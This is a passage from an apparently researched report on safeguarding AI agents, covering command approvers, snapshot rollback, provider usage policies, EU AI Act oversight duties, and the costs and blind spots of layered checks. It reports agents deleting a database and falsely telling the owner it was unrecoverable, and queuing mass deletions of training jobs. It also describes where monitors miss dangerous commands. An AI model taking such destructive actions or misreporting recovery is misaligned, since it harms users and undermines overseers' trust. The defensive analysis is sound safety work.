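Wu and colleagues ran the 682 SABER tasks that need only shell commands. They also built a benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, with 102 dangerous tasks based on 13 small projects. In each dangerous task, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does the job but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. The tool may be a readable script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. Each dangerous task also has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the command in the safe version is a mistake.

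They compared Caper with six existing systems. The table includes the best of the six on each benchmark, which was auto mode on SABER and YoloFS on YoloFS-Ext. All figures are percentages of tasks. Every test used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent.

| System | SABER: harm | SABER: completed safely | YoloFS-Ext: harm | YoloFS-Ext: completed safely | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7 | 57.4 | 71.6 | 17.6 | – |
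| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8 | 44.0 | 62.7 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| YoloFS | 21.2 | 54.1 | 35.3 | 22.5 | – |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0 | 45.5 | 6.9 | 40.2 | 2.0 |
| Caper | 6.7 | 48.6 | 7.8 | 60.8 | 1.0 |

Each system ran each task only once, so small differences may be due to chance, but the main ones are too large for that. On SABER, the 95% confidence interval is 5.0–9.1% for Caper and 12.2–18.0% for auto mode. Wu and colleagues revised SABER's scoring to remove false alarms, but Caper also did best under the original scoring, with 9.0% against at least 16.0% for the other systems. The researchers replaced auto mode's classifier model with GPT-5.6 Luna, which they also used as Caper's approver, so the auto mode figures don't describe Anthropic's usual product.

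Caper blocked almost a quarter of all commands on SABER and reduced the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 57.4% without approval to 48.6%. Every SABER task contains a hazard, so Caper would probably block a smaller share of commands in ordinary work.

On YoloFS-Ext, observing a command's effects did most to prevent needless blocks, because only a real run could show that a suspicious-looking tool was harmless. Without a report of the effects, the same approver allowed harm in 17.6% of dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the matching safe tasks. When a model predicted the effects from the command and the files it used, harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the safe tasks.

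However, YoloFS-Ext is an easy test of judgement. An approver that saw only the command and the report, without the user's request, allowed harm in 1.0% of dangerous tasks and blocked no twins. It did well because the hidden harm always destroys a file that the task gave the tool no reason to touch. In real work, a user may well want a file deleted, so the approver has to understand the request. On SABER, which tests this better, Caper still left harm in 6.7% of tasks.

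### Letting a person judge the result

Some designs let the agent finish and then ask a person whether to keep the result. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that people can judge an outcome more easily than the code that would produce it. Their system, GoEX, lets users undo an action when possible, for example by copying an email before deleting it. When an action can't be undone, GoEX limits the possible damage in advance, such as by letting the agent read emails but not send them.

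*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, by Zhong, Liao and colleagues, presents YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user commits or discards the changes. After each command, the agent sees a list of what changed and can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS can also ask the user before the agent reads a sensitive file, because restoring a snapshot can't make a leaked secret private again.

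In their own test, Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks with hidden side effects. The agent noticed the damage and undid it in eight of them. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, even when a deployment script deleted the source code after copying it. The user could still have rejected those changes. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed an average of 0.4 user interactions per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and had almost the same success rate.

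Wu and colleagues found YoloFS less effective. On YoloFS-Ext, 36 of the 102 dangerous runs (35.3%) ended in harm. The agent undid changes in 66 runs, and only 3 of those ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 runs in which it undid nothing. They conclude that something other than the agent should judge the changes before they are committed. But they scored the files before any user had reviewed them, so the 35.3% is the share of runs in which safety would depend on the reviewer.

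Neither study tested how well people review such changes. A list showing that the source folder is gone is much easier to judge than a command such as "make clean", and the user has to concentrate only once. But after a long session the list may contain hundreds of changes, and a tired user could approve them all at once. Caper's approver avoids this by judging one command at a time, so it may suit long unattended runs better. The two methods would also work together if an approver checked each command and a person reviewed the final result.

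### Products that rewind an agent's work

Backup companies now sell tools for reversing agents' mistakes in live systems. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* describes Rubrik's tool, which takes snapshots and can roll back an agent's changes to files, databases, configurations and code. According to Help Net Security's *Cohesity adds recovery capabilities for AI agents and the data they manage* (2026), Cohesity's product can also restore an agent's own memory and settings. If an attacker has altered the agent's memory, the agent could repeat the damage after a restore that covers only the data. PCtipp's *Wenn KI-Agenten ausser Kontrolle geraten* describes Commvault's AgentRecover, which traces an agent's actions and the systems they affected, then restores what changed.

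These are mostly the companies' own descriptions, so a buyer should practise a full restore before giving an agent more freedom. The backups must also be out of the agent's reach, as the PocketOS case showed. Snowflake's *AIエージェントが失敗したときの最後の防衛線とは* (2026) explains that the company offers backups that not even an account administrator can alter or delete.

Staff shouldn't rely on the agent to tell them whether recovery is possible. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr. It told him that nobody could restore the database, but according to IT Brew, Replit's checkpoints restored it.

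### What a rollback can't repair

Rubrik's head of AI, Devvret Rishi, told IT Brew that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo. Sent messages and data leaks are also harder to undo. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a rollback screen that marks the steps that cannot be reversed, so users don't assume everything has returned to normal.

Retrying after a fault can also add to the harm. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated a service that completes an action but loses the confirmation, so the agent receives only an error. When the software simply retried, it duplicated the outside effect in 53% of trials, for example by charging a customer twice. The main experiment used two small models, but the retry rule was part of the software. The remedy is an idempotency key, a code attached to each request that lets the service recognise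 a repeat. These keys eliminated duplicates in the subscription and wire transfer tests, but only three of the 12 test services recognised them, and six had no protection against duplicates.

Even a successful restore can destroy good work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, had someone else edit it afterwards, and then restored the original version, which erased the later edit every time. A method that merged the versions kept the later edit if it was in a different paragraph, and left the file alone if both edits had changed the same line. Similarly, removing a database table that an agent created also removes everything people have since added to it.

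Restoring also takes time and often fails. Zhong and colleagues collected reports of file damage. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable and another 29% took substantial effort to repair.

Trial runs have a different weakness, because a container doesn't fully match a production system. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their containers don't reproduce cloud permissions, services that run for months, or systems with many users. A database upgrade that takes a second on a small copy might lock the live database for an hour. A command that needs the internet may fail in a trial without network access, unless the organisation supplies simulated replies. Malicious software can also detect that it is in a test environment and stay inactive. Wu and colleagues did not test Caper against attackers who adapt to it in this way.

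### Where the four deployments can use these methods

The agent that maintains cloud servers can benefit most from trial runs and ways to undo changes. It can try scripts in a container, take a snapshot before changing a database, and use soft deletes for storage. In IT Brew, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends leaving critical changes to a fixed script that also writes an "undo file" with the original state or the exact steps for restoring it. *POLAR* (2026) describes a more automated system, STRATUS, which carries out cloud repairs in small batches and uses a separate agent to undo a batch depending on a severity score. Changes to live traffic are harder to try out because they affect customers immediately.

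The bulk text service can keep the previous labels and switch back to them if a new batch turns out to be faulty. This requires little more than storage if no customer has already acted on the new labels.

Delayed commit is the most useful method for the retailer. Its software could hold refunds for a few hours before sending the money, which would give staff time to notice a sudden rise in refunds to one account. Each refund also needs an idempotency key, so that a lost confirmation doesn't lead to a second payment.

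The clinic can undo very little. Its staff can reverse a mistaken appointment change if nobody has taken the slot, and the software can hold a risky answer until a nurse has read it. But the clinic can't undo a disclosure or wrong advice, so it has to put most of its effort into checks before the software acts.

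## What do laws and provider policies require in regulated work?

When a clinic uses an AI assistant, the company that supplies the model sets conditions on how the clinic checks the answers, and medical regulators and the European Union's AI Act may add others. A retailer that uses the same model to answer questions about kettles has far fewer obligations. These rules already tie safety measures to fields of work, as Verma and colleagues recommend. But the rules often require review by a qualified person, which the RAIL Guard guidance recommends only for system administration.

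### What Anthropic and OpenAI require of customers

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists 11 high-risk areas: law, medicine, investment and tax advice, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and decisions in civil or immigration cases. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, dates the current version to 12 November 2026.

When a customer uses Claude to make a recommendation about a specific person in one of these areas, a qualified person must meaningfully review it before anyone receives it as advice or acts on it. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation, relevant training or experience, and a licence if the law requires one for the work. The customer must also tell the person concerned that AI helped produce the recommendation.

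Adjusting a dose is on the medical list, so an assistant built on Claude can't tell a particular patient what to do about a missed dose until someone qualified has read the answer. Having a safety service rewrite the answer doesn't meet this condition. The assistant may still explain how a medicine works in general, or help a patient understand advice that a doctor has already given. But a patient who has read the general explanation may well ask, "So should I take mine now?", and the software has to detect that the question has become personal.

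An earlier update to Anthropic's policy limited these requirements to outputs that reach consumers, but the current version applies to anyone who makes such a recommendation, including an employer who uses Claude internally to rank job applicants. If 1,000 people apply and a reviewer spends three minutes on each, the review takes 50 hours. The employer can reduce that time with fixed rules, such as rejecting applicants who lack a required driving licence, because the policy exempts rules that leave the model no judgement about the person.

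Where the law allows it, Anthropic also waives human review for some decisions that wholly favour the person, such as paying an insurance claim in full or granting a public benefit. A partial payment still needs review. The waiver sensibly saves reviewers' time, since a mistake in the person's favour is unlikely to harm them. The insurer or the public bears the cost of such mistakes, so an organisation would still want spending limits and audits.

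For machines that could injure someone, Anthropic requires limits on force, speed or dose that the equipment enforces independently of the model. A qualified person must be able to stop the machine, and it must go into a safe state if it loses its connection to Claude.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are shorter and leave more to the customer's judgement. They forbid tools that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence, unless there is "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". They also forbid automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as medicine, law, employment, credit, insurance, migration and critical infrastructure. The policies don't define appropriate involvement, so a doctor who approves the clinic's standard answers in advance might satisfy OpenAI, but would not satisfy Anthropic if the assistant then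 adapted those answers to individual patients.

OpenAI's policies cover actions and transactions as well as advice, which suits agents better. They contain no general duty to tell the person affected that AI was involved. OpenAI's terms of use, however, forbid using output about a person for decisions that have a legal or material impact on them, including medical and employment decisions. Read literally, this ban has no exception for human review, so an organisation should check which of OpenAI's agreements governs its account.

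Neither company's list is a good fit for the agent that maintains cloud servers. Deleting a rental firm's bookings, as happened at PocketOS, isn't a recommendation about an individual, and it would count under OpenAI's policy only if it materially affected someone's rights, safety or similar interests. Both lists mainly cover harm to individuals, so an organisation that treats them as complete lists of dangerous uses would overlook some of the most destructive actions an agent can take.

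Providers also have limited ways to enforce these conditions. They can monitor traffic and suspend customers, but they usually can't see whether a nurse read an answer after it left their servers.

### How the EU AI Act classes a use as high-risk

The AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, is the European Union's main law on AI. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two ways a system can qualify as high-risk.

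The first concerns products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body before sale. The second is a list of uses in Annex III of the Act. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the list includes recruitment, creditworthiness, life and health insurance pricing, education, critical infrastructure and migration.

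A system on the list is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person's assessment. Software that converts job applications to a common format might qualify for this exemption, but software that ranks the applicants would not, because it evaluates them using their personal data. This counts as profiling under the Act, and a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. A provider who relies on the exemption must document the reasons and register the system.

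The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explain that classification starts from the purpose the provider specifies. This gives a company a reason to sell its product as a general assistant without mentioning medicine. The Act limits this tactic by placing the provider's duties on anyone who repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. Sorting emergency patients by urgency is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so if the clinic used a general assistant for this, it could take on those duties.

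The server agent will usually fall outside the high-risk category, which covers AI in critical digital infrastructure only when it is a safety component. A system meant only for automation or performance optimisation has no safety function, according to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. The Act's high-risk duties may therefore not apply even to an agent that can delete a company's entire database.

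### When the duties apply

The 2026 amendments delayed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026, because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were not ready in time. The new dates apply even if the standards are late again.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
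| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The retailer must therefore already tell shoppers that they are talking to an AI system, but nobody yet has to meet the Act's requirements for risk management or human oversight.

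Some systems may avoid those requirements for years longer. A provider that lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a new copy in 2029 of a product that first went on sale in 2027. This exception may matter less for systems built on language models, because providers replace the models often. One of the first disputes under the Act will probably be whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

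### Risk management under Article 9

The amended text of *Article 9*, on the European Commission's website, requires the provider to repeat a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are in normal use and foreseeable misuse, learn from data gathered after release, and adopt measures against them.

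Under Article 9, the provider must also first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks that design can't eliminate, and provide information and training to the organisations that use the system. For the clinic's assistant, this order favours restricting the record tool over adding a guard.

The remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard and overall. RAIL Guard's combined score would be poor evidence of this, because it can hide a low safety score. The provider must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds chosen in advance, so it cannot pick a threshold after seeing which one gives the best result, as some triage research did.

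The article doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. A provider could decide that missing one dangerous answer in 50 is tolerable, and an authority would then have to argue that it isn't. Standards may eventually narrow the range of acceptable risk, but the delay in writing them is one reason the duties don't apply yet.

### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice abnormal behaviour, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

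Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, how much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and its context of use. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every output. A provider could meet Article 14 with an interface that lets staff monitor many decisions and interrupt the system, so in this respect the Act is less strict than Anthropic's policy.

Remote biometric identification is the exception, because at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These systems compare people's faces or other physical features with a database, usually from a distance and without their active involvement. The Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justifies the requirement by the serious consequences of an incorrect match. The rule does not cover checks that only confirm someone is who they claim to be, such as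 those used to unlock a door.

The case for a second reviewer is stronger when true matches are rare. Suppose a system scans 100,000 people, three of whom are on a watch list, and wrongly matches one person in 10,000. Even if it finds all three, about ten of its 13 matches will be wrong. If one reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of the false matches, about two innocent people will face consequences. Requiring confirmation from a second reviewer who makes independent mistakes at the same rate would reduce that to an average of 0.4.

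The benefit depends on how "separately" the two reviewers work. Two people who see the same blurred photograph beside the system's suggested name will tend to make the same mistakes. If the second also knows that the first has confirmed the match, the extra review may add little. The Act lets the two reviewers come from different organisations, which could help, but doesn't require it.

EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for a second person in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A wrong match in these fields can lead to detention.

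### Checking every order on a stock exchange

In fast markets, people can't review every trading decision by hand, but automated checks can cover them all. Since 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required brokers to run such checks under Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. Before then, some brokers let customers send orders to an exchange in the broker's name without any checks, a practice called naked access.

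When a trading program submits an order, the broker's software must test it before it reaches the exchange. The software rejects the order if the price or size is outside set limits, if it appears to be a duplicate, if it would take the customer or the broker past a credit or capital limit, or if the customer isn't allowed to place it. These tests only compare numbers and look up entries in lists, so computers can do them in millionths of a second. With a narrow exception for some regulatory checks, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over the limits, so a customer can't raise its own credit limit. The broker must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

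Fixed limits are good at catching some errors and blind to others:

| Failure | Result |
|---|---|
| Someone types three extra zeros in the quantity | Blocked, if the order exceeds the size limit |
| The price is far from the current market price | Blocked |
| A fault sends the same order repeatedly | Blocked, if the duplicate check recognises it |
| Thousands of small orders add up to a huge position | Blocked only by a limit on the total |
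| The program buys the wrong share in a normal quantity | Passes |
| A trader places normal-looking orders to mislead others | Passes, so the broker has to look for it afterwards |

The fourth case is Knight Capital, a large US broker ruined by a software error in August 2012. Its staff installed new software on seven of eight servers, and old code on the eighth began sending orders without registering that it had already filled them. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The trades covered 397 million shares, or about 100 per trade, so a limit on the size of single orders would have helped little. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the shares accumulated, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders.

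A limit also has to be hard to override. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. The trader dismissed a pop-up without having to scroll through all the warnings in it. British regulators found that the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The rest went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled. The case fell under British rules, not the SEC's, but it shows that an automatic block can limit an error when a warning doesn't.

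The market access rule weakens the case for following the RAIL Guard guidance in pairing high throughput with selective checks. An organisation can apply a simple fixed limit to every action with almost no computation. The retailer could cap each refund, cap the total refunded per hour, and reject duplicates, however many shoppers it serves.

The method works because an order states its price and quantity in separate fields, and because brokers can measure most of the risk in money. An answer about a missed dose has no field that shows whether the advice is dangerous. For text, fixed limits can handle only small parts of the checking, such as blocking a dose above the maximum listed for a medicine.

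### Decision support that a clinician can check

In medicine, US law makes the amount of regulation depend partly on whether a professional can check the software's reasoning. The 21st Century Cures Act, passed in 2016, exempts software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
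3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations, and so need not rely primarily on them.

A program that warns a doctor about two interacting drugs and shows the guideline and the patient's prescriptions could meet all four criteria. One that produces an unexplained risk score would fail the fourth, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could then regulate it as a device. In its guidance, the agency recommends that software describe its logic, data and limitations in plain language. It also recognises that a professional may not have time to review the basis for an urgent recommendation.

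In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on software that gives one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The earlier guidance generally treated such software as a device. The agency now doesn't intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The exemption covers support for professionals, so the clinic can't use it for an assistant that advises patients directly. A patient usually can't judge whether the stated basis for a recommendation is sound. If the assistant drafts an answer for a nurse instead, the same recommendation may qualify. Having a nurse read the answer first may matter more to the clinic's legal position than any improvement to the model.

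Professional review can fail because someone who is able to check a model's advice may not do so. The doctors in the Pakistani trial could have questioned ChatGPT's faulty advice, but it still lowered their scores. Links to the guideline and the patient's record are a better basis for review than the model's explanation, because a nurse can verify them.

### Where Singapore puts human approval

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which IMDA published in January 2026, is voluntary. Instead of listing regulated fields alone, it recommends human approval at specific points in an agent's work:

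- high-stakes actions, such as changing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending a message or making a payment
- unusual behaviour, such as using a database that the task doesn't need
- actions above a limit that the user has set, such as purchases over a certain price

This covers system administration, which the other rules leave out. The agent at PocketOS would have needed approval in any industry because deletion is irreversible. The clinic also wouldn't need a nurse to approve the assistant's search for opening hours.

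Applied literally, though, the second point would produce too many requests. A retailer's assistant, for example, sends messages all day, and none of them can be unsent. An organisation would have to consider severity and reversibility together, as Dayos did when it sorted its IT tickets. IMDA does anticipate that reviewers will tire, and it recommends short requests with enough context to decide, training in how agents typically fail, and regular audits of whether the oversight works.

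### Can a rule make human oversight effective?

The main criticism of these rules is that requiring a person to be present doesn't ensure that the person will notice mistakes. Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and found that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require. He also argued that the requirement does harm, because it makes a flawed system look acceptable and lets its makers and the agency that bought it shift the blame to the person overseeing it.

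The experiments on human reviewers support the first part of this argument. An employer could comply with the wording of many policies by having one employee approve 500 rankings a day. An applicant the system wrongly rejected would then be worse off than before, because the employer could point to a human decision.

Defenders of the AI Act can answer that it requires *effective* oversight, mentions automation bias, and requires staff to have the training and authority to overrule the system. Governance specialists quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* add that oversight was never meant to deal with every risk, and that it depends on the overseer's skills and standing in the organisation. Article 9 supports the first of these points, since it puts safer design before controls. This is a good reply to the charge that the Act relies on a human alone, but it is less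 convincing on automation bias, because there is little reason to think that knowing about the bias frees people from it.

Human review also has purposes besides catching errors. A person who loses a benefit or a job may need someone who can hear their side, make an exception and answer for the decision. Better software wouldn't remove that need. But it is a stronger reason for a right to appeal to a person than for having someone approve every decision in advance. Appeals are also rarer, so an official can give each one careful attention.

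Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before the public or its representatives approve a system, an agency would have to show that using an algorithm is appropriate at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. Producing this evidence would take time and money, and small organisations would struggle to do it. They could use results from similar workplaces, or the provider could run the tests once for many customers.

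The AI Act could partly achieve this without new legislation. Article 9 already requires tests against thresholds chosen in advance, and standards could specify that providers test the system together with its human overseers, using cases that contain known errors. A provider that claimed nurses would catch the assistant's dangerous answers would then have to report how many they caught while handling as many cases per hour as the clinic expects.

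## Which combination fits each kind of deployment?

Laws and provider policies require minimum safeguards for some deployments, such as having a qualified person review advice to a particular patient. Beyond that minimum, an organisation can compare the cost of each check with the harm it is likely to prevent. This comparison becomes unreliable when a loss would be ruinous, when several checks miss the same cases, or when attackers adapt.

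### A rule for when a check pays

A check pays for itself if

p × r × L > c + (1 − p) × f × k

- **p** is the chance that a case is harmful.
- **r** is the share of harmful cases that the check catches.
- **L** is the loss when a harmful case goes through.
- **c** is the cost of running the check once.
- **f** is the false-block rate.
- **k** is the cost of one false block.

The left side is the average loss the check prevents per case. The right side is the price of the check plus the average cost of stopping harmless cases.

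The rule comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, looked for the design with the lowest expected loss for a machine that could either name a smudged character or decline to name it. Researchers now call declining the reject option. Chow derived the general relation between errors and refusals in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If the loss is 1 for an error and 0.2 for a refusal, the machine should name a character only when it is more than 80% sure.

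DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, apply the same logic to AI agents that can hand a decision to a person. They assume the person is always right, so r = 1 and there are no false blocks. The rule then becomes p > c / L, so the agent should ask when its chance of being right is below 1 − c / L. If the loss from a mistake is four times the cost of the person's time, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure.

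The money figures below are illustrative, and so are the shares of refunds and server commands that are harmful. The error rates come from experiments where suitable ones exist.

### The retailer's refunds

Suppose one refund in 200 is mistaken or fraudulent (p = 0.5%) and loses the shop $80, and a guard catches 80% of these. Each check costs $0.002. The guard stops 0.4% of legitimate refunds, the rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode on its own staff's tool calls, and each of these costs $2 in staff time. Per refund, the check

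- saves 0.005 × 0.8 × $80 = $0.32
- costs $0.002 + 0.995 × 0.004 × $2 = $0.01

The retailer gains about 31 cents for each refund it checks, so it has reason to check them all unless checking has some other drawback. Any delay is likely to be short. Guards that call one small model took 0.12–0.60 seconds per task in robot tests by Wang and colleagues, and even at 0.6 seconds, waiting would have to cost the retailer more than 50 cents per second to cancel the gain.

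The guard's errors matter much more than its price. With the other figures unchanged, the check costs more than it saves once it blocks more than about 16% of legitimate refunds. In the independent test of auto mode by Ji and colleagues, the classifier caught only about 30% of the unauthorised actions it checked and blocked 32% of the authorised ones. At those rates, checking a refund would save $0.12 and cost $0.64. A refund with a stated amount and account is easier to judge than the vague requests in that test, but the retailer should still try the guard on a few hundred of its own past refunds before relying on it.

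For order lookups, the same check can cost more than it saves. If showing the wrong delivery date costs the shop $1, the check saves $0.004 per lookup but costs $0.01. The retailer can leave lookups unchecked, provided its software limits them to the shopper's own orders. Whether to check every call or only selected ones therefore depends on the type of call, and a single deployment can do both.

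### Labels for product reviews

A wrong label on a product review might cost a cent. Suppose a fuller check costs $0.002 and catches 80% of wrong labels, and a false alarm costs nothing because the service simply labels the review again. The rule becomes

p × 0.8 × $0.01 > $0.002

so the check pays only where more than 25% of labels are wrong. In the data of Verma and colleagues, 26.2% of the least confident quarter of answers failed. If the labels failed at the same rates, checking that quarter would barely break even, with a gain of about $24 a day on 250,000 checks. Checking all million labels would lose about $1,200 a day.

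A quarter of the labels is also an arbitrary cutoff. The labels with the lowest confidence are probably wrong more than 26.2% of the time, and those near the cutoff less often. The service would do better to find the confidence level at which one label in four is wrong and check every label below it.

About 6.5% of answers in the middle two quarters failed, so checking labels with that failure rate would save money if each check cost less than about $0.0005. If the shop also began using the labels to find reports of dangerous products, and a missed report cost $1, checking would be worthwhile wherever more than 0.25% of labels were wrong, which would include even the most confident quarter, with its failure rate of 0.56%.

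### Commands on live servers

Suppose one in 1,000 commands from the agent that maintains cloud servers is dangerous, and a dangerous command costs $50,000 on average. The expected loss is then $50 per command. An engineer's approval takes about a minute and costs $1.

If an engineer's approval is the only check, it saves more than it costs. Testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, and an engineer who did equally well would save $6.80 per command. But auto mode's classifier stopped 89% of the same commands, which would save $44.50. Once the classifier is in place, the engineer's r is the share of dangerous commands that only a person stops. That share was 6 in 1,053, which would save only $0.29 per command, less than the approval costs.

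The table gives the result for 1,000 commands, leaving out the classifier's own small cost:

| Check | Expected loss that remains | Cost of approvals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Person approves every command | $43,200 | $1,000 | $44,200 |
| Classifier checks every command | $5,500 | $0 | $5,500 |
| Both | $5,200 | $1,000 | $6,200 |

Requiring an engineer's approval as well as the classifier would be worthwhile if the engineer caught at least 18% of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed. The testers caught 5%. An engineer who knows the system might catch 18% when reviewing a few requests a day, but probably not when reviewing hundreds.

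The organisation can make better use of its engineers by asking them only about commands that could cause far larger losses. At the testers' catch rate, a $1 approval is worth its cost once the expected loss from a command exceeds about $175, for example a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $175,000. In an example from Anthropic's own work, an agent in a long session tried to stop processes across about two thousand groups of containers and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. The classifier flagged the command, but asking an engineer to spend a minute reviewing it would also have been justified.

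### Repairing or withholding the clinic's answers

The clinic has to choose between ways of handling an answer that has already failed a check. Server-side rewriting brings more answers above the pass mark, and self-repair keeps them more useful. Let V be the cost of an answer that still fails after repair, and U the value of one point on the five-point utility scale. With the rates from Verma and colleagues, server-side rewriting is better if

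(0.969 − 0.866) × V > (4.78 − 3.65) × U

or 0.103 × V > 1.13 × U. A remaining violation must therefore cost about 11 times as much as a point of utility. This uses self-repair's convergence on the five "fixable" dimensions. On all eight, its convergence falls to 60.3% and the ratio to about 3. The higher ratio is the fairer one for the clinic, because rewriting did not improve the other three dimensions anyway.

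The risk of a wrong dose doesn't by itself justify rewriting. The harm could easily outweigh 11 points of utility, but V is an average over all the answers that still fail, and few of those are dangerous. The two sides of the formula also overlap in medicine, because a less useful answer can itself cause harm.

The clinic can avoid the choice by sending failing answers to a nurse, who can still use a rewritten answer as a draft. In the experiment, about 34 of every 1,000 healthcare answers failed. If a nurse spends ten minutes on each, at $1 a minute, review costs $340 per 1,000 questions, or 34 cents per question. Suppose harmful answers cost $10,000 each on average and the evaluator catches half of them. Review then saves money if more than about one answer in 15,000 is harmful. Nobody has measured the evaluator's catch rate in a clinic, but even at 5%, review would save money if more than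 about one answer in 1,500 was harmful.

### Checks that miss the same cases

The server example shows how little a check may add once another is in place. Safety engineers call using several protections "defence in depth". *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares the protections to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. Two checks that each miss 10% of dangerous cases together miss 1% if their errors are unrelated, but still 10% if they miss exactly the same cases.

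Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured where real checks fall between these extremes. The test set contained 560 dangerous agent actions. Yang ran them past 174 fixed rules, which search the text of an action for known patterns, and past several AI models acting as judges. One judge missed 59 of the 560. The table shows how many of those 59 another check caught:

| Added check | Its miss rate alone | Caught, of the 59 | Expected if errors were unrelated |
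|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 13.4% | 52 | 51 |
| Another AI judge | 10.5% | 30 | 53 |

The other judge was more accurate than the rules, but adding it helped much less. Together the two judges missed 5.2% of the dangerous actions, but would have missed only 1.1% if their errors had been unrelated. The rules and one judge together missed 1.3%.

Yang expresses this as the number of independent checks that a combination is worth:

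n = ln(P) / ln(g)

Here P is the share of dangerous cases that every check misses, and g is the geometric mean of the checks' individual miss rates. For the two judges, n is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3. For the rules and one judge, n is about 2.1, so together they worked about as well as two independent checks.

Choosing a second judge from another company didn't help. A DeepSeek model's errors overlapped with those of the other judges about as much as three Anthropic models' errors overlapped with each other. One reason is that some cases are hard for every model, though Yang could not determine how much of the overlap this explains.

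A check's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how much it adds to other checks. Extra rules for cloud systems cut the rule set's misses by a fifth, but the judges were already stopping every dangerous action the new rules caught. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself, still caught a few that three judges had let through.

Rules help only where someone has written the right ones. The standard rules missed 53% of 87 dangerous actions involving cloud accounts, databases and similar systems, which they weren't written for. On a set of risky commands from another research team, every check missed most cases, and the rules' errors overlapped more with the judges'. An organisation that runs servers needs rules for its own systems before it can expect results like those in the table.

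*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, makes a similar distinction between redundancy and independence. The collider's protections against cryogenic accidents include pressure relief, oxygen monitoring, ventilation and access control. These measure or control different things, so one fault is less likely to disable them all. The server agent's equivalents are a key that can't delete storage, a classifier that checks commands, and a backup in a separate account. A misleading command may get past the classifier, but it doesn't give the key new permissions or reach the backup.

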